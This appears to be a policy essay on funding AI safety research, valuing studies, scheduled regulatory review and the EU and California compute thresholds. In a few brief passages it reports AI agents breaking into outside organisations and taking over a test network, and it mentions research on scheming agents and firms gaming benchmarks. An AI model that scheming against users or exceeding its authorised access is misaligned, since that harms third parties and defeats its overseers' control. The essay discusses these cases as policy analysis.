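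Britain's grants are small compared with what it spends on its own institutions. AISI received an additional £120 million in October, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The government says its Budget allocated £500 million to AI testing and cyber defence, but much of that will go to protecting schools, hospitals and councils rather than to research.

The AI Biosecurity Lab is a much larger mitigation project. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes plans to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. These measures would help against a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one, so the government doesn't need to know how much AI helps attackers before funding them.

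Canada pays for university research through CIFAR, which runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that four Canadian researchers, two of them its own, had won funding through the Alignment Project. In the EU, some funding comes from national governments. Germany's research ministry, for example, funded the project behind *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), which looks for options that politicians could act on. American researchers can apply for computing power and AI models through the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot scheme.

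Adding up national sums would count some work twice, because many studies have several funders. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), a study of models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, acknowledges the German ministry, the Canadian programme and at least three private funders.

The leading developers don't publish what they spend on safety research, so a good comparison with company spending isn't possible. Their joint grants to outsiders are modest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported just over $5 million for 11 projects, including one at the non-profit Apollo Research on detecting AI agents that scheme against their users. Philanthropy is a larger source. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) alone planned to spend $40 million on 21 areas of technical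 safety research.

### How funders choose priorities

The best-known attempt at an international agenda is the Singapore Consensus, which researchers from several countries drew up at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. It divides technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Risk assessment is mainly measurement, and developing trustworthy systems is mainly mitigation. Control needs both, since an operator has to notice a problem before stopping it. The list helps funders spot gaps, but it doesn't rank the topics, so they still have to decide which ones to fund.

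O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to provide a ranking. They divided the field into 105 research areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one. They used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
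- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25. The table lists the top five areas and, for contrast, two that the experts considered important but hard to advance with $10 million.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings |
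|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Security of the software supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 6–7 |
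| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, partly because the $10 million test favours work that a small team can finish in two years. Access control, which would make AI models harder to steal or misuse, scored higher on importance than tests of hacking ability. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly recommend small grants for evaluations now and larger programmes of two to five years for security.

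A single rating could change the order of the top areas. If one of the three people who rated forecasting at 5 for importance had given it a 3, it would have dropped from first place to sixth. The researchers recruited mainly people who had published in these areas, who may overrate their own subject. Only one respondent who gave an affiliation worked mainly for a government. The ratings are also nearly two years old, and governments have since put a lot of money into testing, so the next £10 million may do more good elsewhere. The ratings are more reliable for areas with more responses. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, for example, and it still came sixth.

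People who advise on priorities may profit from them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, recommends protocols for auditing AI companies and standards for top-level red-teaming. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such services, and they disclose that the recommendations could expand the company's market. The recommendations may well be right, since people who do the testing know what is missing. But a government should consult experts who have no stake in the recommendations before it funds them.

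### What a study is worth

A funder can estimate the value of a study from how much its result would improve the government's decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some risk is real. Acting costs £50 million and fully prevents the harm. If the risk is real and nobody acts, the loss is £1 billion.

Without a study, doing nothing has an expected cost of 10% × £1 billion, or £100 million. Acting costs £50 million, so the government should act. (The 10% chance is above the 5% break-even point for these figures.)

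A perfect study would show whether the risk was real before the government had to decide. The government would then spend the £50 million only in the 10% of cases where it was needed, at an expected cost of £5 million. The study is therefore worth £50 million − £5 million = £45 million.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test misses 20% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases, and the government acts only if the test raises an alarm.

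| Case | Chance | Cost in that case | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger, alarm | 10% × 80% = 8% | £50 million | £4 million |
| Real danger, missed | 10% × 20% = 2% | £1 billion | £20 million |
| Safe, false alarm | 90% × 10% = 9% | £50 million | £4.5 million |
| Safe, no alarm | 90% × 90% = 81% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | 100% | | £28.5 million |

The test is worth £50 million − £28.5 million = £21.5 million, a little under half the value of perfect information. The largest grant in the Alignment Project's first round was £1 million. A grant of that size would pay for itself if it had a 5% chance of producing such a test.

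Researchers can use the same arithmetic to decide what to improve. Halving the share of dangers the test misses, from 20% to 10%, would add £9.5 million to its value, while halving the false alarms would add only £2.25 million. If the test missed more than about 43% of real dangers, it would be worth nothing, because the chance of danger after a clean result would still be above 5% and the government would have to act anyway.

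Mitigation research can reduce the value of measurement. Suppose engineers halve the cost of acting to £25 million. That saves £25 million, because the government was going to act anyway. But the test is now worth only £0.75 million, because it prevents much less unnecessary spending and still misses just as many dangers. If a safeguard is cheap enough, requiring everyone to adopt it makes more sense than paying to find out who needs it.

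All of these values assume that officials can and will act on the result. Even an excellent study has no value in this calculation if it would not change any decision. Britain's shortage of legal powers therefore lowers the return on its research, because the government may only be able to request changes in response to a clear finding from AISI.

### Dependence on the companies

Companies control much of what publicly funded researchers need. Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models they tested, but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence about that model. Companies also provide some of the money. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to two-thirds of the AI Biosecurity Lab's resources. A researcher who expects to need more credits next year has a reason to avoid embarrassing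 the company that provides them.

The Alignment Project has some protection against this. Outside reviewers and a board assess the proposals, and the money comes from more than a dozen funders, so the programme could survive without any one of them. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, has argued that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers can avoid asking for permission by using open-weight models on public computers, though those models lag behind the best closed ones. For a study that requires a company's newest model, researchers still need either the company's goodwill or a legal right of access.

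### Research that also advances AI

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford have an Alignment Project grant to make the training of AI models more predictable, which could help developers steer models away from bad behaviour more reliably. The project will also test whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance. One respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues worried that forecasting, the top-ranked area, could also advance capabilities, because learning how abilities emerge could help developers produce them.

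Most projects funded with at most £1 million are unlikely to change the pace of progress much, because companies already spend heavily on faster training, but small teams do sometimes find large improvements. The Challenge Fund's condition that the work would not otherwise happen should filter out some of these projects, because companies have every reason to pay for faster training themselves but less reason to pay for research on hidden dangers in their own models. Funders could also review results before publication when a method seems more useful for building powerful models than for controlling them.

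### Slow grants

The Alignment Project planned to tell applicants its decisions in November 2025 but did not announce the awards until February 2026, seven months after the programme opened, though some winners may have heard earlier. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* appeared seven months after the announcement. At METR's estimated pace, models' time horizons would grow about 15-fold over those 14 months. AISI also normally pays its grants monthly in arrears, which is hard on a small non-profit that has to pay salaries first.

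Funding can also stop after a government has promised more. In February, the government promised a second round for the summer. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications had closed by August and AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had turned down another job to wait for the second round would have lost a year.

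Smaller grants can be awarded faster. The Challenge Fund's timetable allows eight to ten weeks from application to decision, and a government laboratory can redirect its own staff within days. It therefore makes sense to use in-house teams for questions about particular models, since a measurement of one model's abilities probably won't be useful in two years. Slower grants are better suited to methods that should still be useful then, such as a better way to detect hidden abilities.

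### When study becomes an excuse

A government can avoid a decision by commissioning more research. Casper and colleagues proposed 15 process rules to prevent this by producing evidence while other decisions are pending. But someone still has to decide what happens to the public while that evidence is being gathered.

Extending the earlier example shows the cost of waiting. Suppose the £50 million precaution costs £10 million a year for five years, and the £1 billion loss, if the risk is real, is spread evenly over the same period. The imperfect test takes a year. The government can either do nothing during that year or start the precaution at once and review it when the result arrives.

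| First year | Expected cost of the first year | Expected cost of the next four | Total | Saving compared with acting for all five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% × £200 million = £20 million | £22.8 million | £42.8 million | £7.2 million |
| Take the precaution | £10 million | £22.8 million | £32.8 million | £17.2 million |

The £22.8 million is the expected cost from a 17% chance of paying £40 million for the precaution and a 2% chance of losing £800 million to a missed danger. The study is worthwhile either way, but it is worth more than twice as much if the precaution is in place during the research.

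Waiting does even more harm if the danger is growing. The Straits Times reported that Burnham told the parliamentary committee there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The count depends on how well investigators can recognise AI's part in an attack, so the true increase may be smaller, but officials who want to wait for a study should allow for some increase when they estimate the harm from delay.

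Acting first isn't always right. If the first year of the precaution cost £30 million instead of £10 million, for instance because developers had to build a new system, waiting for the result would be cheaper. A temporary precaution can also become permanent if nobody is required to look at the study when it arrives. The government can guard against that by setting an end date when it commissions the research, so that keeping the precaution requires a new decision.

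## Revising the rules as evidence arrives

An end date forces someone to review a precaution. Governments have often promised to review whole bodies of rules but have seldom done so. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) noted in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* that every US president from Carter to Clinton told federal agencies to review their existing rules. Only one of these administrations published an account of the results.

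### What planned adaptation requires

McCray and colleagues looked for American programmes that did better. They counted a programme as *planned adaptation* if it committed in advance to reconsidering the rule from scratch and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. They collected 32 candidates, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and only five qualified.

The researchers excluded over half of the candidates because there was no evidence that they had happened or because they had changed nothing of substance. Six were policies that promised a review every two, three or five years. Some of the rest met only one condition. A few agencies changed their rules without studying what the rules had done. The road safety agency studied its past rules closely, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust a rule.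 AISI could end up in the same position, since it steadily produces findings but Britain has no frontier AI rules to revise.

The best of the five programmes covers air pollution. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. Its scientists summarise the research, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. Reviews have both tightened and relaxed limits.

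For airborne particles, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. Studies found that the smallest particles were most strongly linked to illness. The EPA had started by measuring all the particles in the air, then switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. If it had changed only the permitted amount, it would have kept limiting total particles rather than the ones most strongly linked to illness. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that imply controlling particles accounts for about two-thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation, though with very large uncertainty.

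The EPA often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. These lawsuits are a reason to set fixed dates, because it is much easier to sue an agency that has missed a deadline than one that had none.

Aviation regulators revise safety rules in response to accidents rather than on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil air accident and advises the regulator on what to change. The board was part of the Department of Transportation until 1975. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft, critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice, and Congress responded by making it independent. It has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have adopted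 over 80% of them.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are somewhat separate from the people who change the rule. Outsiders, usually Congress, tended to impose the arrangement, because the agencies didn't want it. Officials feared that frequent changes would make rules harder to enforce and make the agency look weak, and some said they lacked the resources to reopen old decisions. McCray and colleagues also speculate that companies would prefer a bad rule to one that keeps changing.

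Their exploratory survey relied on informal enquiries, covered one country and did not compare the five programmes with similar ones that never revise their rules. It is good evidence that planned adaptation is feasible, even for important and contested rules, but weaker evidence that it produces better rules. Its most useful argument for AI is that few people will pay for research on a question the government regards as settled, whereas a scheduled review gives researchers and funders a date to work towards.

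### Four tools for revision

Legislators can build revision into a law in several ways, and many laws combine them.

| Tool | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | An agency must reconsider the rule on a schedule | US air pollution limits, every five years | Agencies miss the date, or the science moves faster than the schedule |
| Expiry clause | A rule or power ends unless lawmakers renew it | The European Commission's power to amend parts of the AI Act, which lasts five years from August 2024 | Renewal becomes routine; this power renews itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
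| Delegated power | A legislature lets another body change specified details without a new statute | The Commission's power over the AI Act's compute threshold | The body may not use it |
| Automatic review | A change in some indicator obliges a named body to open a review | The EU's thresholds for clearing derivatives | Somebody has to judge whether the change is large enough |

The derivatives rule is the most recent example, and AI regulators could copy much of it. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency or a barrel of oil. EU law requires firms with large holdings to put certain contracts through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and pays if one of them fails. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending the regulatory technical standards* (2026), adopted on 14 July, resets the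 thresholds above which holdings count as large. For contracts outside a clearing house, the threshold is €3 billion in foreign exchange and €4 billion in commodities and emission allowances together. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the Council and the European Parliament could still object before the regulation took effect.

A new article, 11b, requires the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to check a list of indicators at least once a year. The indicators include prices, volatility, inflation, the share of transactions that firms clear and the state of the world economy. If ESMA finds "significant changes", it must start a review of the thresholds. The article gives no figure for "significant", so ESMA keeps some discretion over whether to start one.

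The process is still slow by AI standards. ESMA began consulting in April 2025, and the Commission adopted the regulation 15 months later. Such delays matter less for financial thresholds because they lose value slowly. With inflation at 2%, a limit in euros loses about 6% of its real value in three years. The EU's compute threshold may have lost over 90% of its value over the same period, measured by the capability it represents.

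### Article 51 and Annex XIII

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model that exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is presumed to have high impact capabilities. Its developer must then notify the Commission, but may argue that the model is an exception.

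For models below the line, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including special kinds such as biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
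- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model
- the number of registered end-users

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies these provisions to ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Its training took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because it works with the biological data that Annex XIII singles out. A model that handles only proteins arguably isn't general-purpose, in which case this part of the Act doesn't apply. The example still shows why the Act needs a second route, because a small specialised model could be more useful to someone making a weapon than a chatbot that took a hundred times as much computing.

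### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that it thinks fell short but can't rule out. Its list ends with models from mid-2025, so the true total is now higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

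Many of these figures are estimates, because developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI estimated some models' compute from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. It put Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25, so the true figure could be below the threshold. The Commission can demand the real number from the developer, but verifying it is harder.

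### Too high and too low at once

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute that buys the ability 10^25 operations once bought is, after t years:

C = 10^25 / g^t

If efficiency triples yearly, the compute needed to match a model trained at the 10^25 threshold falls after three years to about 3.7 × 10^23, or 1/27 of the threshold. Legislators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, so those three years have now passed.

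A factor of three is close to a widely used estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, to 4.4 × 10^23 after three years. Their 95% interval for the halving time, five to 14 months, gives a range of 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24. Even at the slowest rate in that interval, a developer could now match a 2023 model trained at the threshold with about a sixth of the compute. The estimate leaves out the gains in reasoning models since then, so the true decline could be faster.

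By this reasoning the threshold is far too high, but most people who want to change it think it is too low, because the largest training runs have grown so much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, which means a 64-fold increase in three years. A threshold that kept its original distance from the frontier would now be about 6.4 × 10^26.

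The two answers differ by a factor of about 1,700, and the choice between them depends on what the threshold is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold as those models improve. That makes some sense for cyberattacks, if defenders use the newest models to fix whatever an older one could exploit. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, because a model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus wouldn't become safer when a rival released a stronger one.

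Lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 isn't practical, though. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 by May 2025, so the lower threshold would probably cover hundreds of models today, most of them harmless and too many for a unit of 36 people to examine. It is more workable to let the compute threshold rise slowly and use the Annex XIII criteria to catch dangerous models below it. That only works if the Commission looks for such models, because their small training runs won't bring them to its attention.

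### Where the EU's review stands

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and allows it to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission makes these changes by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. A recital lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for change. The Act doesn't set how often the threshold must be reviewed, though as adopted in 2024 it required the Commission to consider every year whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses.

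Few dispute that the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models needs to change. A statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in 2025 acknowledged that many models had probably passed the threshold and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision.

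Some lobbyists have asked for the threshold to be raised to 10^26. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceed that. Both of the listed models from the French company Mistral would fall below the new threshold. The reduction in the number of models covered would be temporary, because Epoch AI's median projection was for about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and over 200 by 2030.

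The Commission has also had technical advice from outside studies, which its research centre published in October 2025 as the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. In one of them, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular review periods and continuous assessment by regulators and experts. Another study in the collection would identify high-impact capabilities directly. Its method combines a model's scores on several benchmarks, weighting them by a statistical method that finds what the scores have in common, and compares the total with that of a reference model chosen by the regulator. A further study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, suggests a way to measure how widely people use a model, since a biased model may do serious harm just because many people use it.

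Little has visibly happened since. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. That is an odd choice if the criteria are meant to catch what the threshold misses. By April, four months before it was due to gain the power to enforce the rules, the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

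The threshold remains at 10^25. When the scientific panel met in November to plan its first work, the European Commission listed evaluations and several kinds of risk among the topics but did not mention the threshold. Relevant material is available. Uuk reports that the AI Office presented a survey of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to two other advisory bodies that month.

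An equivalent of Article 11b could turn that survey into a review. The AI Office would publish a few indicators every year, such as the number of models above the threshold, the estimated gain in efficiency and the best test results of any model below the threshold. It would have to open a review if, for example, efficiency had tripled since the last one, or if a model below the threshold matched one that the Office already treated as dangerous. The Commission could still keep the threshold unchanged, but it would have to give reasons.

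### California's yearly check

Unlike the EU, California requires a regular review. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to consider every year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers, including its threshold of 10^26 operations. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must take account of other governments' thresholds, scientific developments, whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify this.

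But the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. The Commission can change its threshold without a new statute but has no deadline for considering a change. A law that combined California's yearly duty with the Commission's power to amend would probably work better than either.

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, urged lawmakers to make thresholds adaptable by providing ways to replace the measure itself as well as update its value, much as the EPA did when it moved to smaller particles. The report considered compute a useful first filter but advised against relying on it alone. SB 53 partly follows this advice, because its yearly review covers the whole definition and not just the exponent.

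### Have test results changed policy?

A decision that follows a finding may have other causes. The evidence for a link is strongest when the people who made the decision cited the finding, or when a rule already tied the two together. It is weak when the decision was coming anyway. These are some of the better-documented cases so far:

| Finding | What followed | Evidence that one caused the other |
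|---|---|---|
| Companies' tests in 2025 could not rule out help with biological weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models | Strong: the companies gave this reason |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside organisations in mid-2026 | On 24 August the Commission sent general information requests to developers | Weak: its powers had begun on 2 August, and it would probably have sent them anyway |
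| The same incidents | The Commission sent both companies further questions in the autumn | Strong: the questions were about the incidents |
| The same incidents, and AISI's own in July | In October Britain announced another £120 million for AISI | Unclear: the money also fits a wider plan for AI |
| AISI's letter of 29 November on the limits of safety techniques | Burnham warned a parliamentary committee the next day that AI could outpace human control | Strong for the warning, but it changed no rule |
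| Two models took over AISI's Zero Energy network | In December the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments | Strong: the centre was responding to the results, but its advice is not binding |

Test results have changed safeguards, questions and advice, but in none of these cases did a government change a binding rule because of its own test of a model. This is partly because several of the findings are only weeks or months old, and partly because few rules exist that a finding could change. The cyber centre could respond quickly because it needed no new law to give advice, and it already understood the test from helping to review the network's defences.

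Britain also provides a case in which evidence accumulated and no law followed. An AI safety bill lapsed in 2026, although AISI had been reporting rapid gains in dangerous capabilities since the previous year. A bill lapses when the parliamentary session ends before both houses have passed it, and many run out of time whatever their merits, so the lapse does not show that Parliament weighed the evidence and rejected it. The safest conclusion is that AISI's findings were not enough to secure the bill time in a crowded timetable.

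California provides the clearest example of evidence leading to binding law. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the academics reported. There is good evidence that their report influenced the law, because the governor had asked for it and the law's opening findings mention the group's recommendations. But the academics had drawn mainly on published research and the history of other industries, such as tobacco and energy, and had not tested any models. Their report supported transparency rules, for which general evidence is enough, but it could not have justified a particular capability threshold.

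The influence of test results would be easier to trace if institutes made formal recommendations. The US transport safety board's proposals and the responses to them are on record, so anyone can work out that American authorities adopt over 80% of them. AISI and CAISI could likewise attach a numbered recommendation to each important finding, with a deadline for ministers or regulators to accept it or explain why not. These records would also show which findings led to no action.

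### How revision goes wrong

A threshold may become outdated because nobody has to review it, as has happened with the EU's. But regular revision also has problems, and the most awkward is that people respond to whatever the regulator measures. Under what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

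If regulators used a combined benchmark score to decide which companies faced the AI Act's heaviest duties, companies near the threshold would have the same reason to score badly as under an automatic trigger. The proposed method also relies on public benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises on which leading models already score close to 100%. A regulator that adopted the method would need to use private tests and replace them regularly. Each replacement makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones, so the regulator should run the old and new tests on the same models for a while before retiring the old one.

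Constant change is a problem for companies, and the EU's AI Act has recently given them good reason to complain. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk uses of AI by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. The EU amended the Act to postpone the duties on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. A company that had spent money preparing for the original date, August 2026, was worse off than a competitor that had assumed the EU would miss it.

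The Commission had first proposed an automatic trigger: the duties would start once the standards and other aids were ready, or on a final date if they were not. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties* that governments thought the plan lacked clear criteria and predictability. The final amendment fixed the dates instead. The governments' objection also matters for frontier-model triggers, because a company can plan around a date or a formula it can calculate for itself, but can't easily plan around an official's judgement that something is "ready" or "significant".

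A published formula could make a threshold both adaptable and predictable, much as some countries raise tax thresholds with inflation. For example, next year's threshold could be one-tenth of the largest training run known this January. Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold of this kind would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, while a fixed one would capture more every year. Companies would have many months' notice, and the AI Office could plan its staffing. However, the developer with the largest training run would have to disclose its compute, and the threshold would keep rising past models whose dangers had not changed. A regulator could reduce the second problem by keeping any model that had failed a dangerous-capability test under the stricter rules, even after the threshold rose above it.

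Finally, politicians can override the evidence. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, with its 10^26 reporting threshold, on his first day back in office. No study had shown that the threshold was too high or too low. France and Germany likewise argue for raising the EU's threshold mainly because of the cost to local companies, which is a legitimate concern but not evidence about risk.

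Elected governments are entitled to accept a risk that their scientists consider serious, but they may pressure the scientists to understate it so that nobody has to defend the decision. Congress removed the transport safety board from the Department of Transportation to prevent such pressure. CAISI has been becoming less independent, if the former officials are right that its staff now report informally to the White House. A president could still ignore the results of an independent institute with a duty to publish, but the public would be able to see that.
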